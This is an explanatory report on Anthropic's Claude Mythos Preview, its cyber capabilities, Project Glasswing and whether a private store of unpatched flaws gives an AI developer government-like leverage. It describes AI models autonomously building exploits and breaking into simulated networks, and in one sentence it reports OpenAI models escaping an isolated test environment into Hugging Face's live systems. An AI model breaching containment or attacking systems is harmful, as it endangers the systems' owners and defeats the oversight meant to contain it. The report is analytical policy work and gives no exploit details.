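# Private power over critical software: AI developers, cyber capability and government

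## What the claim is and what it depends on

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that can find flaws in widely used software and develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to a chosen group of technology firms so that they could repair important systems before comparable tools spread. The same day, the journalist Kelsey Piper remarked that a private company now had "incredibly powerful zero-day exploits of almost every software project you've heard of". *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, a column in the newsletter Platformer, cited her remark as a sign that power was becoming more centralised.

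Until then, people had associated secret stocks of exploits mainly with intelligence agencies and criminals. Piper's remark therefore raises both a technical question and the political question of whether a company in this position has a kind of leverage that otherwise belongs to governments. Leverage here means the ability to change what others do because they depend on the holder or are exposed to it, even if the holder never uses that ability.

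Taken literally, the remark goes a little further than Anthropic's account. The company reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and working exploits for many of them. The difference between a flaw and an exploit is important here.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. For example, many programs use Log4j, a free component that volunteers maintain, to keep records. An online shop might use it to record every name visitors type into its login box. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a new feature that contained a mistake. Log4j would treat certain text in a record as an address, fetch whatever program it found there, and run it. A visitor who typed the right line into the login box could therefore take over the shop's computer.

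An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. The Log4j exploit required little more than that line of text and a server the attacker controlled. Other vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit, and some can only be used to crash a machine.

The mistake was in Log4j for eight years. A vulnerability is called a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it, because the maker has had no days to fix it. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed a description of the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit behind Log4j. The email was private because researchers in this field generally practise coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker first and publish only once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, says in its *Coordinated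 Vulnerability Disclosure Process* that it aims to have everyone involved disclose at the same time, so that users get the warning and the fix together.

That did not quite work with Log4j. According to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, Apache's programmers wrote the fix in a public code repository and posted a trial version on 6 December. Three days later, a Chinese security firm published a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit. The board thought the firm might have worked out the flaw from the trial version but could not confirm this. Apache rushed out the finished patch on 10 December.

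A patch, an update that removes a vulnerability, protects a computer only once somebody installs it. Until then it can help attackers, who may compare the old and new code to find the mistake. Within five days of the disclosure, one internet company was counting 400 attempted attacks a second.

Log4j also shows why a flaw in shared code is much worse than a flaw in one firm's own program. Developers had built the component into thousands of other packages, and other people had built those packages into their systems, so one mistake exposed hundreds of millions of devices. No list of users existed, so security staff first had to find out whether they were running it. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board expected vulnerable copies to survive for perhaps a decade or longer. It also found, somewhat to its surprise, that attackers had used the flaw less than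 many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure.

Scrutiny does not reliably catch such mistakes. The oldest flaw that Anthropic publicised stayed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), the programmer who introduced it in 1998 recalls having reviewed the code, committed it and forgotten about it.

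It is sensible to keep a flaw secret for a while as the software's maker works on it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), published in July by the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and its British, Dutch and Japanese counterparts, warns against long embargoes. An attacker may find the same flaw independently, and each additional party that knows about it could leak it. Both risks grow with the number of secrets a single organisation keeps.

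### The argument behind the remark

Piper made an observation and left the argument implicit. To get from "a company has found many flaws" to "a company has government-like leverage", one needs something like five premises:

1. Capability lead: the company's model finds and exploits flaws that other people's tools and staff miss.
2. Shared software: those flaws sit in code that very many organisations run.
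3. Slow patching: the flaws stay open for a long time after somebody finds them.
4. Few rivals: hardly anyone else can offer, or counter, the same capability.
5. Weak outside constraint: no public authority effectively decides what the company does with it.

Log4j is enough to show that software is shared in the relevant sense. There is also good evidence that patching is slow. In a study of more than 13,000 organisations by the telecoms company Verizon, reported by CyberScoop, the median time to patch a flaw fully was 43 days, up from 32 a year earlier. These organisations had completely fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already use, down from 38%. AI adds to the number of flaws waiting to be patched. Six weeks after Glasswing began, according to Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, reviewers had confirmed more than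 1,500 serious flaws in open-source projects and makers had patched almost 100.

The number of rivals can change from month to month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a small number of firms in two countries produce the most capable models, and that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer in April that within "something like six months" open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, might catch up at finding bugs. Tests by the British and American governments in July had mixed results. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 got through a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. It did not achieve the most severe kind of exploit on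 any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of about twenty.

The premise about outside constraint looked weaker after June than it had in the first weeks. That month the US Commerce Department used export controls, a tool meant for other purposes, in a way that led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline everywhere. In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* had argued that no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back and no government could have stopped a release. That claim was too strong, but officials had to improvise the constraint, and no settled procedure governed its use.

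The last premise, the capability lead, is the one most likely to be wrong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the existing trend in developing exploits, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI could not say how large the advance was in finding flaws, because spending on the search jumped after April along with discoveries, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited piece of networking code, the search turned up one low-severity flaw and four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos did better than the tools the maintainers already had.

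If the company's lead turned out to be small, the software would be no safer, since more people could attack it, but the danger would no longer amount to one company's power. The claim would be weakened less if the other premises were false. Fast patching would make the company's leverage brief, and strong competition would let customers switch to another company. Strong law would leave the capability with the company but put someone else in charge of how it is used.

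### Four forms of leverage

A developer might hold one kind of leverage without the others, and might lose each kind at a different speed. For the cases below, this report provisionally divides leverage into four forms.

Piper was referring to the power that comes from knowing about unpatched flaws. A developer with this knowledge can see where others are exposed before they can, and decides when to tell them. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This form of power shrinks as flaws are patched, so a company that discloses them promptly is steadily giving it up.

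If a developer restricts access to a model, its staff also decide whose systems are repaired first. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Glasswing exposed a governance gap*, considers this from the position of a middle power. An American company will tend to see the "credible defenders" as the firms behind infrastructure that Americans use. A citizen of another country might have included their own government's cybersecurity agency. This can happen even if the developer keeps no flaw secret and bears no ill will, because restricting access means that some systems are repaired later than others.

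A different kind of leverage comes from withdrawing or altering a service that others rely on. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy when Anthropic took its models offline in June. They use the term "dependent states" for countries with no frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability. Alteration can be harder to notice than withdrawal. Anthropic at first made Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, give worse answers to some users who asked about advanced AI research, without telling them. It reversed this after protests.

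The last form is the ability to attack. A developer can run its own model without the safeguards that apply to customers, and it does not need a stockpile of exploits if it can produce a new one when it wants. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers without formal security training had asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning. An attack can also happen without anyone deciding to carry it out. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards escaped a test environment that the company believed was isolated and got into the live systems of another firm, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski attributed this to poor containment by the people running the test. Computer-crime law forbids deliberate attacks, which restrains the use of the capability but does not remove it.

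A company can lose one of these forms of power and keep another. If it lost its technical lead, it would soon have little private knowledge of serious flaws. But it might still have considerable power over a ministry or hospital group that had built its working routines around the company's service and would find it expensive to leave.

### Three questions about government-like power

Many companies have leverage over other people, and it would be odd to call each of them a government. Three questions help to mark the difference, and they complete the working scheme:

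- Can those affected refuse, or go elsewhere?
- Can anyone lawfully overrule the holder?
- Must the holder give reasons and hear appeals?

Residents cannot decline a government's laws, and most cannot easily move away. Constitutional governments make up for this because courts and legislatures can overrule officials, and officials often have to explain themselves. An ordinary company owes its customers few explanations, but they can leave. Power becomes quasi-governmental when a private holder controls matters that governments usually decide but lacks a government's duties to those affected. The clearest case would be one in which those affected cannot refuse, nobody can overrule the holder, and the holder does not have to explain its decisions.

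Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, derives a similar test from European human-rights law. Under this test, the risk is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. Neither size nor market share alone counts against a company.

A hospital that dislikes Anthropic can refuse to buy its products, but it cannot stop Anthropic from knowing about a flaw in the operating system on the hospital's computers, even if it has never dealt with the company. Competition between AI developers does little to reduce the leverage this knowledge gives, because a second developer with an equally capable model is another party that knows about the flaw.

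Governments, too, can fail to give reasons or allow appeals. Dean Ball's *Leviathan Waking*, a June 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, compares that month's action against Anthropic with the way the US Food and Drug Administration rejects a medicine. The agency must rely on grounds set out by Congress and explain the problem in writing, and the company can appeal inside the agency and then in court. Ball found nothing like this in the action against Anthropic, where there was not even a published policy to criticise. An official who can shut down a model without giving reasons is free of some of the duties that are supposed to distinguish public power from private power.

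### Where people disagree

Some commentators, including Just Security, are alarmed at private power. They think a democracy should not have to rely on the restraint of company executives for the security of banks, power grids and hospitals. Others, including Ball, are alarmed at state power over developers. They fear that without a proper legal framework, officials will use safety controls to dominate companies they dislike. A third group doubts that the capability is exceptional and thinks the first group has mistaken a general advance in AI for something only one company has.

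Fort argues the last of these most directly in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Small, cheap open-weight models recovered much of Anthropic's showcase analysis after Fort's team isolated the relevant code and gave it to them. That gave the models a large head start, since finding the relevant code is a good part of the work. Fort's firm also runs a competing system. Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes the milder claim that Mythos "isn't unique" and is more capable than many earlier models but less capable than those to come.

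The two alarms are easier to combine than they look. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises both, arguing that restricting access to models strengthens a few companies and a few US agencies together, while the slow work of patching goes short of money. Even the two sides of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models appealed to the same principle. Compact's *Big Tech's War on Democracy* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military conducts itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Congress should settle the matter, rather than a company and the Pentagon, though he added that Congress does not move fast.

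## Claude Mythos Preview and the store of unpatched flaws

In April, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview finds flaws other tools miss and that it turns flaws into working exploits. The evidence for these two claims differs considerably in quality, though people often treat them as one. This section begins with exploits because the numbers on them are clearer.

### What Anthropic tested

Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed them in the next release. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partial control in another 29.

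The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws, and many of those attempts may have used the same couple of easy flaws. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to a closely related test in which Mythos Preview fully succeeded 72% of the time, nearly always using the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell to 4.4%, which is probably still better than the older model but much less startling. The exploits also ran against the engine alone, without a complete browser's other layers of protection. Carlini and colleagues report that the model got through those layers in other cases, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched.

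Another test covered about 1,000 open-source projects. The researchers ran each model from about 7,000 starting points in the code and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. The top step is a control-flow hijack, in which the attacker decides what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step in ten different programs, all fully patched, so no existing update would have prevented the hijacks. Ten successes from 7,000 starting points is a low rate, but failed attempts use only computing time.

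Searching is also cheap. A thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and turned up the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. The flaw was the most critical one the researchers found in OpenBSD, and it lets a remote attacker crash a machine but not take control of it.

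Claude Mythos Preview found many flaws in Linux that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a remote attack, because Linux has several layers of defence. In nearly a dozen cases, however, it combined flaws to let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. It also found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another widely used operating system. Without human help, it then wrote an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of a file server.

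Anthropic did not train the model specifically for any of this. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which is a reason to expect it in other companies' models too.

### How a private store builds up

A store of flaws can build up without anyone at Anthropic wanting a stockpile, because the model finds the flaws but people do most of the work that follows. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report that a busy volunteer can act on. Anthropic hired outside security firms to help. It also limited the flow of reports to avoid overwhelming the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. That is largely why more than 99% of the findings were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

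Some flaws in such a backlog are private, meaning that only the finder knows about them. The finder has reported others, but the maintainer has yet to fix them. Users are exposed either way, but private flaws give the finder far more leverage. Until the finder chooses to disclose a private flaw, the maintainer cannot begin a repair and nobody else can warn users to switch off the affected feature. After a report, the maintainer can publish a fix or a warning at any time, so the finder can no longer keep the flaw open, though it could still, in principle, use the flaw to attack somebody.

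The size of the store follows from simple arithmetic, provided that flaws leave it about as fast as they enter:

stock = discovery rate × average time to fix

Suppose a developer confirms 50 flaws a week, takes four weeks to report each one to the maintainer, and the maintainer then takes ten weeks to fix it. Each flaw stays open for 14 weeks, so 50 × 14 = 700 flaws are open at any moment. Of these, 50 × 4 = 200 are private, known only to the developer, and the other 500 are with maintainers. If the developer reports flaws in one week instead of four, the private store drops to 50, even if maintainers work no faster. If a better model doubles the discovery rate and reporting and repair times stay the same, both the private store and the number of flaws with maintainers double.

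But reviewers may not keep up. If they can get through only 30 of each week's 50 flaws, the private store grows by 20 a week, or by more than 1,000 a year. The formula then no longer applies, because the waiting time keeps growing too.

### The backlog from May to November

The real figures suggest that people are falling behind in reviewing the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real but judged only 1,094 to be high or critical.

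Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, relayed figures for the same day from Anthropic's public dashboard to a security mailing list. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. The 97 and the 1,587 describe different groups. The 1,596 reports covered every level of severity, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without a prior check because the maintainers had asked for them that way. Reviewers had therefore checked fewer than 500 before they were sent. Another 827 confirmed flaws that Anthropic estimated to be serious, the most valuable part of the private store, had not yet been reported.

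The latest figures are from 2 November, when Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard. The table uses The Hacker News (2026) figure of 1,726 for the number confirmed in May because it probably includes the less severe flaws, which would make the comparison fairer.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
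| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The November column includes findings from other Claude models, so Mythos Preview does not account for all the growth. Some totals were higher in October than in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

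Even so, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, while the share with one doubled from about 6% to 12%. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported a net average of about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers fixed a little over three a day. If reports stopped and patching continued at that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the queue. This is not a forecast, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release quietly, and some of the unchecked reports will be false alarms.

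In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average held for every flaw it reported, 21 reports a day would leave about 300 open at a time, but the dashboard shows nearly fifteen times as many. The average may be accurate for the flaws that maintainers had fixed by then, but it leaves out those still unpatched. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. In three weeks, business customers used a public Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

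The private part of the store is harder to measure. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of the findings they had reviewed had gone to maintainers. The gap of roughly 4,100 overstates the number of private flaws, since the confirmed total includes duplicates and bugs that somebody had already reported. Anthropic's ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report had 7,349 entries, about 2,260 more than the number of reports sent, and some of those are duplicates or withdrawn. So the number of confirmed flaws awaiting a report was perhaps in the low thousands. About 28,000 more candidates had not been reviewed by an outside firm or sent to a maintainer, and an unknown share of those are real.

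The ledger is also a partial check on the company. Each entry is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of a finding. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not changed them. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company left a finding off the ledger. The dashboard also covers only open-source software. Anthropic's staff found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems as well, and its roughly 50 partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own products.

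Some of the flaws are less private than they seem, and keeping a flaw secret gives a company little control if others can find it independently. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the published entries and found several that maintainers appear to have patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company Aisle had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

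Deadlines are supposed to stop flaws from staying open indefinitely. Anthropic's current policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes. Even if all 629 patches had gone to flaws it had reported by 22 May, more than 900 of those early reports would have had no known patch in November, though some were probably duplicates or false alarms. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts the period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. The shorter periods may speed up some repairs, or they may give attackers details while users are still exposed. They do little about flaws Anthropic has not yet reported, because the period starts only when a maintainer receives a report. The same policy promises to send reports no faster than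 maintainers can absorb them, which is considerate but keeps more of the store private for longer.

### How much of the capability is new

All of this assumes that the findings are real and that other people could not easily have made them. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and David Lie questioned both assumptions in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security ten days after the announcement. They complained that the public had seen selected successes but no false-alarm rate. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure measures how well the model grades flaws, but we can infer very little from it about how often the model reports flaws in sound code.

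Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of the serious-looking findings they had checked by May, and 94.2% of all the findings they had checked by November. These rates are high, but the model had filtered its own findings before reviewers saw them, and Anthropic gave priority to those that looked most serious. The confirmed total also includes real bugs so minor that maintainers are unlikely to fix them. The curl result looks much worse, with four false alarms out of five findings, but that sample is tiny.

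Schneier and Lie also worried about software unlike anything in the training data, such as industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, where they expected the model to do worst without expert help. They feared that an attacker who knows the field could supply the missing expertise, while the 50 or so organisations with access might not include anyone who could do the same for the defenders. The dashboard is little help in judging this risk because most control systems and bank software are not open source.

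The most cited case against Anthropic is Aisle's replication. When Fort, Aisle's chief scientist, gave eight small models the relevant code, all of them spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and one model worked it out fully and another partly. At a critic's suggestion, Fort then showed six models the patched FreeBSD code. Only one reliably recognised that it was safe. Most still reported a flaw, and these false alarms would make them exhausting to work with.

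*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a former penetration tester, raises further problems. Aisle's prompt for the OpenBSD test told the models to consider the comparison that contained the mistake. When another security company, Semgrep, pointed several public models at the right files and only asked them to find vulnerabilities, none found either flaw. The essay also mentions that Schneier, who has cited Aisle's research, is an adviser to Aisle.

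Aisle has since done a fairer test. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that feeds every file of an operating system's core to a cheap model and then has the model question its own findings. The program went through about 35,000 FreeBSD files in ten hours, and the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic filter. Fort's team examined the 30 or 40 most promising, and several were real. One was a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. FreeBSD had not yet decided how serious it was. In separate runs on the file containing Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, most of the models found the flaw at least two times out of three. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

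Semgrep's failure and Aisle's success are compatible if finding flaws depends heavily on the software around the model. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (August 2026) supports this explanation. It describes a system that directs several AI agents, which reproduced findings of the kind Anthropic had announced and discovered new zero-days using older Claude models and a Chinese open-weight one. A casual user of a public model will probably not match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but a skilled team may come close. If so, other people who look hard enough can find many of the flaws in Anthropic's private store.

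Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims to match Mythos at discovering zero-days but expressly does not claim to match it at writing exploits. Anthropic's researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks concerned them most.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of whole attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

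Mythos Preview at first failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never reached the machinery. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version tested in May completed this network in three of ten attempts and the company network in six. This weakens the hope that industrial systems are safe because they are unfamiliar. Still, both networks were easier to attack than real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but did not know how it would fare against good defences.

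In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to combine all the public evidence into a single index of about fifteen tests, most of them on exploits. The estimate of a seven-month lead over the trend comes from this index. Epoch also explained why some evaluators had seen no great advance. Some had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others had used tests so easy that the best models all scored close to full marks.

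There was no comparable test for discovery, so Epoch AI counted the serious flaws published by 21 large software organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Individual companies also found more flaws. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* credits Mythos with 271 of the 423 security flaws that Firefox's developers fixed in April. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to find 75 bugs, compared with its usual five to ten a month.

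These increases coincided with the jump in spending that left Epoch AI unsure how much the model had contributed. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million of free usage. AI systems were also finding many flaws before Mythos Preview. In a US government contest in August 2025, seven teams' systems found 54 new flaws in four hours of computing, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025). By contrast, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls discovery the model's most significant advance. That may be right, but a count of flaws found cannot settle the question unless spending is held fixed.

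Epoch AI guesses that Mythos Preview helps discovery mainly by raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better. Human review is the bottleneck for reports, so a model that wastes less of the reviewers' time could matter more than one that finds more flaws.

How much an attacker would gain from a private store of unpatched flaws depends on the target. *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, points out that most break-ins do not involve a brilliant new flaw. An organisation that is months behind on its updates is already open to attack through old flaws. The store would help most against targets that keep their software up to date, which include many of the organisations that governments most want to protect.

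### HAWK and flaws in the mathematics

In July, Anthropic announced a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a mathematical method for proving that a message comes from its supposed sender. The flaw is in the method itself rather than in a program that uses it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher working with it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly helped keep the project organised.

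The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the lost strength but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. PostQuantum.com reported in September that the designers had withdrawn HAWK the day after the announcement.

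In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the result very meaningful even though it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model applied familiar tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Green suspects there is plenty more to find in the newer kinds of public-key cryptography, because too few people have studied them closely.

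The HAWK attack was easy to check, since anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic's other result that day was harder to check. It was an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, and even on that version it requires far too much computation to run. The model took a week to devise the attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Human checking, already a bottleneck in software security, may soon become one in cryptography too.

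Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and published its research on 28 July, after sharing advance copies with the US government and industry partners. For some weeks, a small group knew about this weakness in a leading candidate for a public standard. This gave them hardly any leverage, because nobody depended on HAWK. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), published by Leiden University, which employs some of the designers, calls the scheme experimental.

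A similar weakness in a widely used method would be much more serious. Fixing it might require replacing the method everywhere, and the effort to standardise quantum-resistant replacements has already taken nearly a decade. The formula's time to fix would then be years, so even one such discovery could give its finder a lasting advantage. Anthropic itself raises this possibility but does not say what it would do, beyond calling for academics, governments and industry to work out an answer.

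## Project Glasswing and the choice of whom to protect first

When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April, it named eleven partners. Three sell cloud computing (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), three make devices or chips (Apple, NVIDIA and Broadcom), and three sell network equipment or security (Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. All eleven are headquartered in the United States. Anthropic also let in more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement.

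Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which pay only for running the model. The thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000, so the credits, if provided in full, would cover at least 5,000 searches of that size. Open-source groups also received $4 million in cash, including $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j. Repair soon became the bottleneck, so the balance between credits and cash looks wrong in hindsight, although members can also use the model to write patches.

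Members could look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, examine compiled programs without the source code, and stage practice attacks on their own systems. In return, they had a weak duty to share information and good practice with one another as far as they were able.

At first, confidentiality agreements made it difficult for members to share their findings outside the programme. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Anthropic loosened the agreements while the programme still had about 50 members, allowing them to pass findings to other companies, regulators and the public. Anthropic said the partners had asked for the secrecy. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. His worry was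 reasonable, because an agreement of this kind could stop a member that finds a flaw in a component from telling competitors that also use it.

### Who got in

On 2 June, Anthropic announced about 150 more members from over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200. They included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also contains the closest thing to a selection rule from this period: a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

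That threshold favours large vendors and large countries. The company that runs the power grid in a country of ten million people could black out the whole country and still affect far fewer than 100 million people. A maker of specialised hospital software would usually fall short as well, even if a failure could kill patients. Anthropic applied the figure to "most" members, so it must have admitted some on other grounds, but it did not explain them.

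Anthropic did not publish a full list of Project Glasswing's members, as CPO Magazine noted in June. The magazine named a few organisations that had confirmed their own membership, including Samsung, the login company Okta, NATO and South Korea's internet security agency, KISA. Others announced their membership separately. Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* covers the British phone company, and the security firm Sophos published its own account of joining. A hospital that wants to know whether its software supplier is a member may therefore have to ask the supplier.

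According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the two months after Project Glasswing's launch lobbying Anthropic for access.

### What members found

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many of the world's websites, had found 2,000 bugs by late May, 400 of them high or critical. Several members told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, says that members together found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 flaws had so far received a high or critical rating.

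Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times greater, because the figures come from a survey of a limited number of members. That may be true, but members with the most to report may have been the most likely to answer. The Reuters report has no figure for how many of the 129,000 flaws members had fixed.

Even on the reported numbers, members verified about 23 times as many flaws as Anthropic's open-source scans did, and in less time. Large companies own a lot of code, which must explain some of the gap, and members also scanned open-source components. These companies have paid engineers who can start on a repair the same day. By May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

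In October, six months into the programme, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and announced help for the operators of power, water and transport systems, including engineers who work on site.

### A vendor inside and a hospital supplier outside

A made-up example shows how early access affects who is protected. A large maker of network equipment joins Glasswing on the first day, but a small company whose software hospitals use to record drug doses does not. Each company's product has 100 serious flaws that the model can find. The large company can fix ten a week, and the small one can fix two.

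Suppose the small company first gets the model's help after 20 weeks. That is about how long Anthropic took to add Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers. Suppose also that attackers get a comparable model after 30 weeks, which is near the early end of the range Anthropic predicted in June for other AI companies.

| Company | Repairs begin | Fixed per week | Flaws open at week 30 |
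|---|---|---|---|
| Large vendor, inside | Week 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Hospital supplier, if it had been inside | Week 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Hospital supplier, outside | Week 20 | 2 | 80 |

Membership would have cut the hospital supplier's open flaws from 80 to 40. The remaining 40 would still be open because the supplier has too few engineers, and no choice of members could have changed that. The hospitals would be worse off than the table shows, because they also have to install each patch.

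Hospitals outside Glasswing still benefit from its large members. Their computers commonly run Microsoft's operating system and Google's browser, so repairs to those products protect them too. This is the best argument for starting with the biggest vendors. Even Schneier and Lie, in an essay that Schneier on Security reprinted from *The Globe and Mail*, call it sensible because those vendors can patch their products before attackers catch up.

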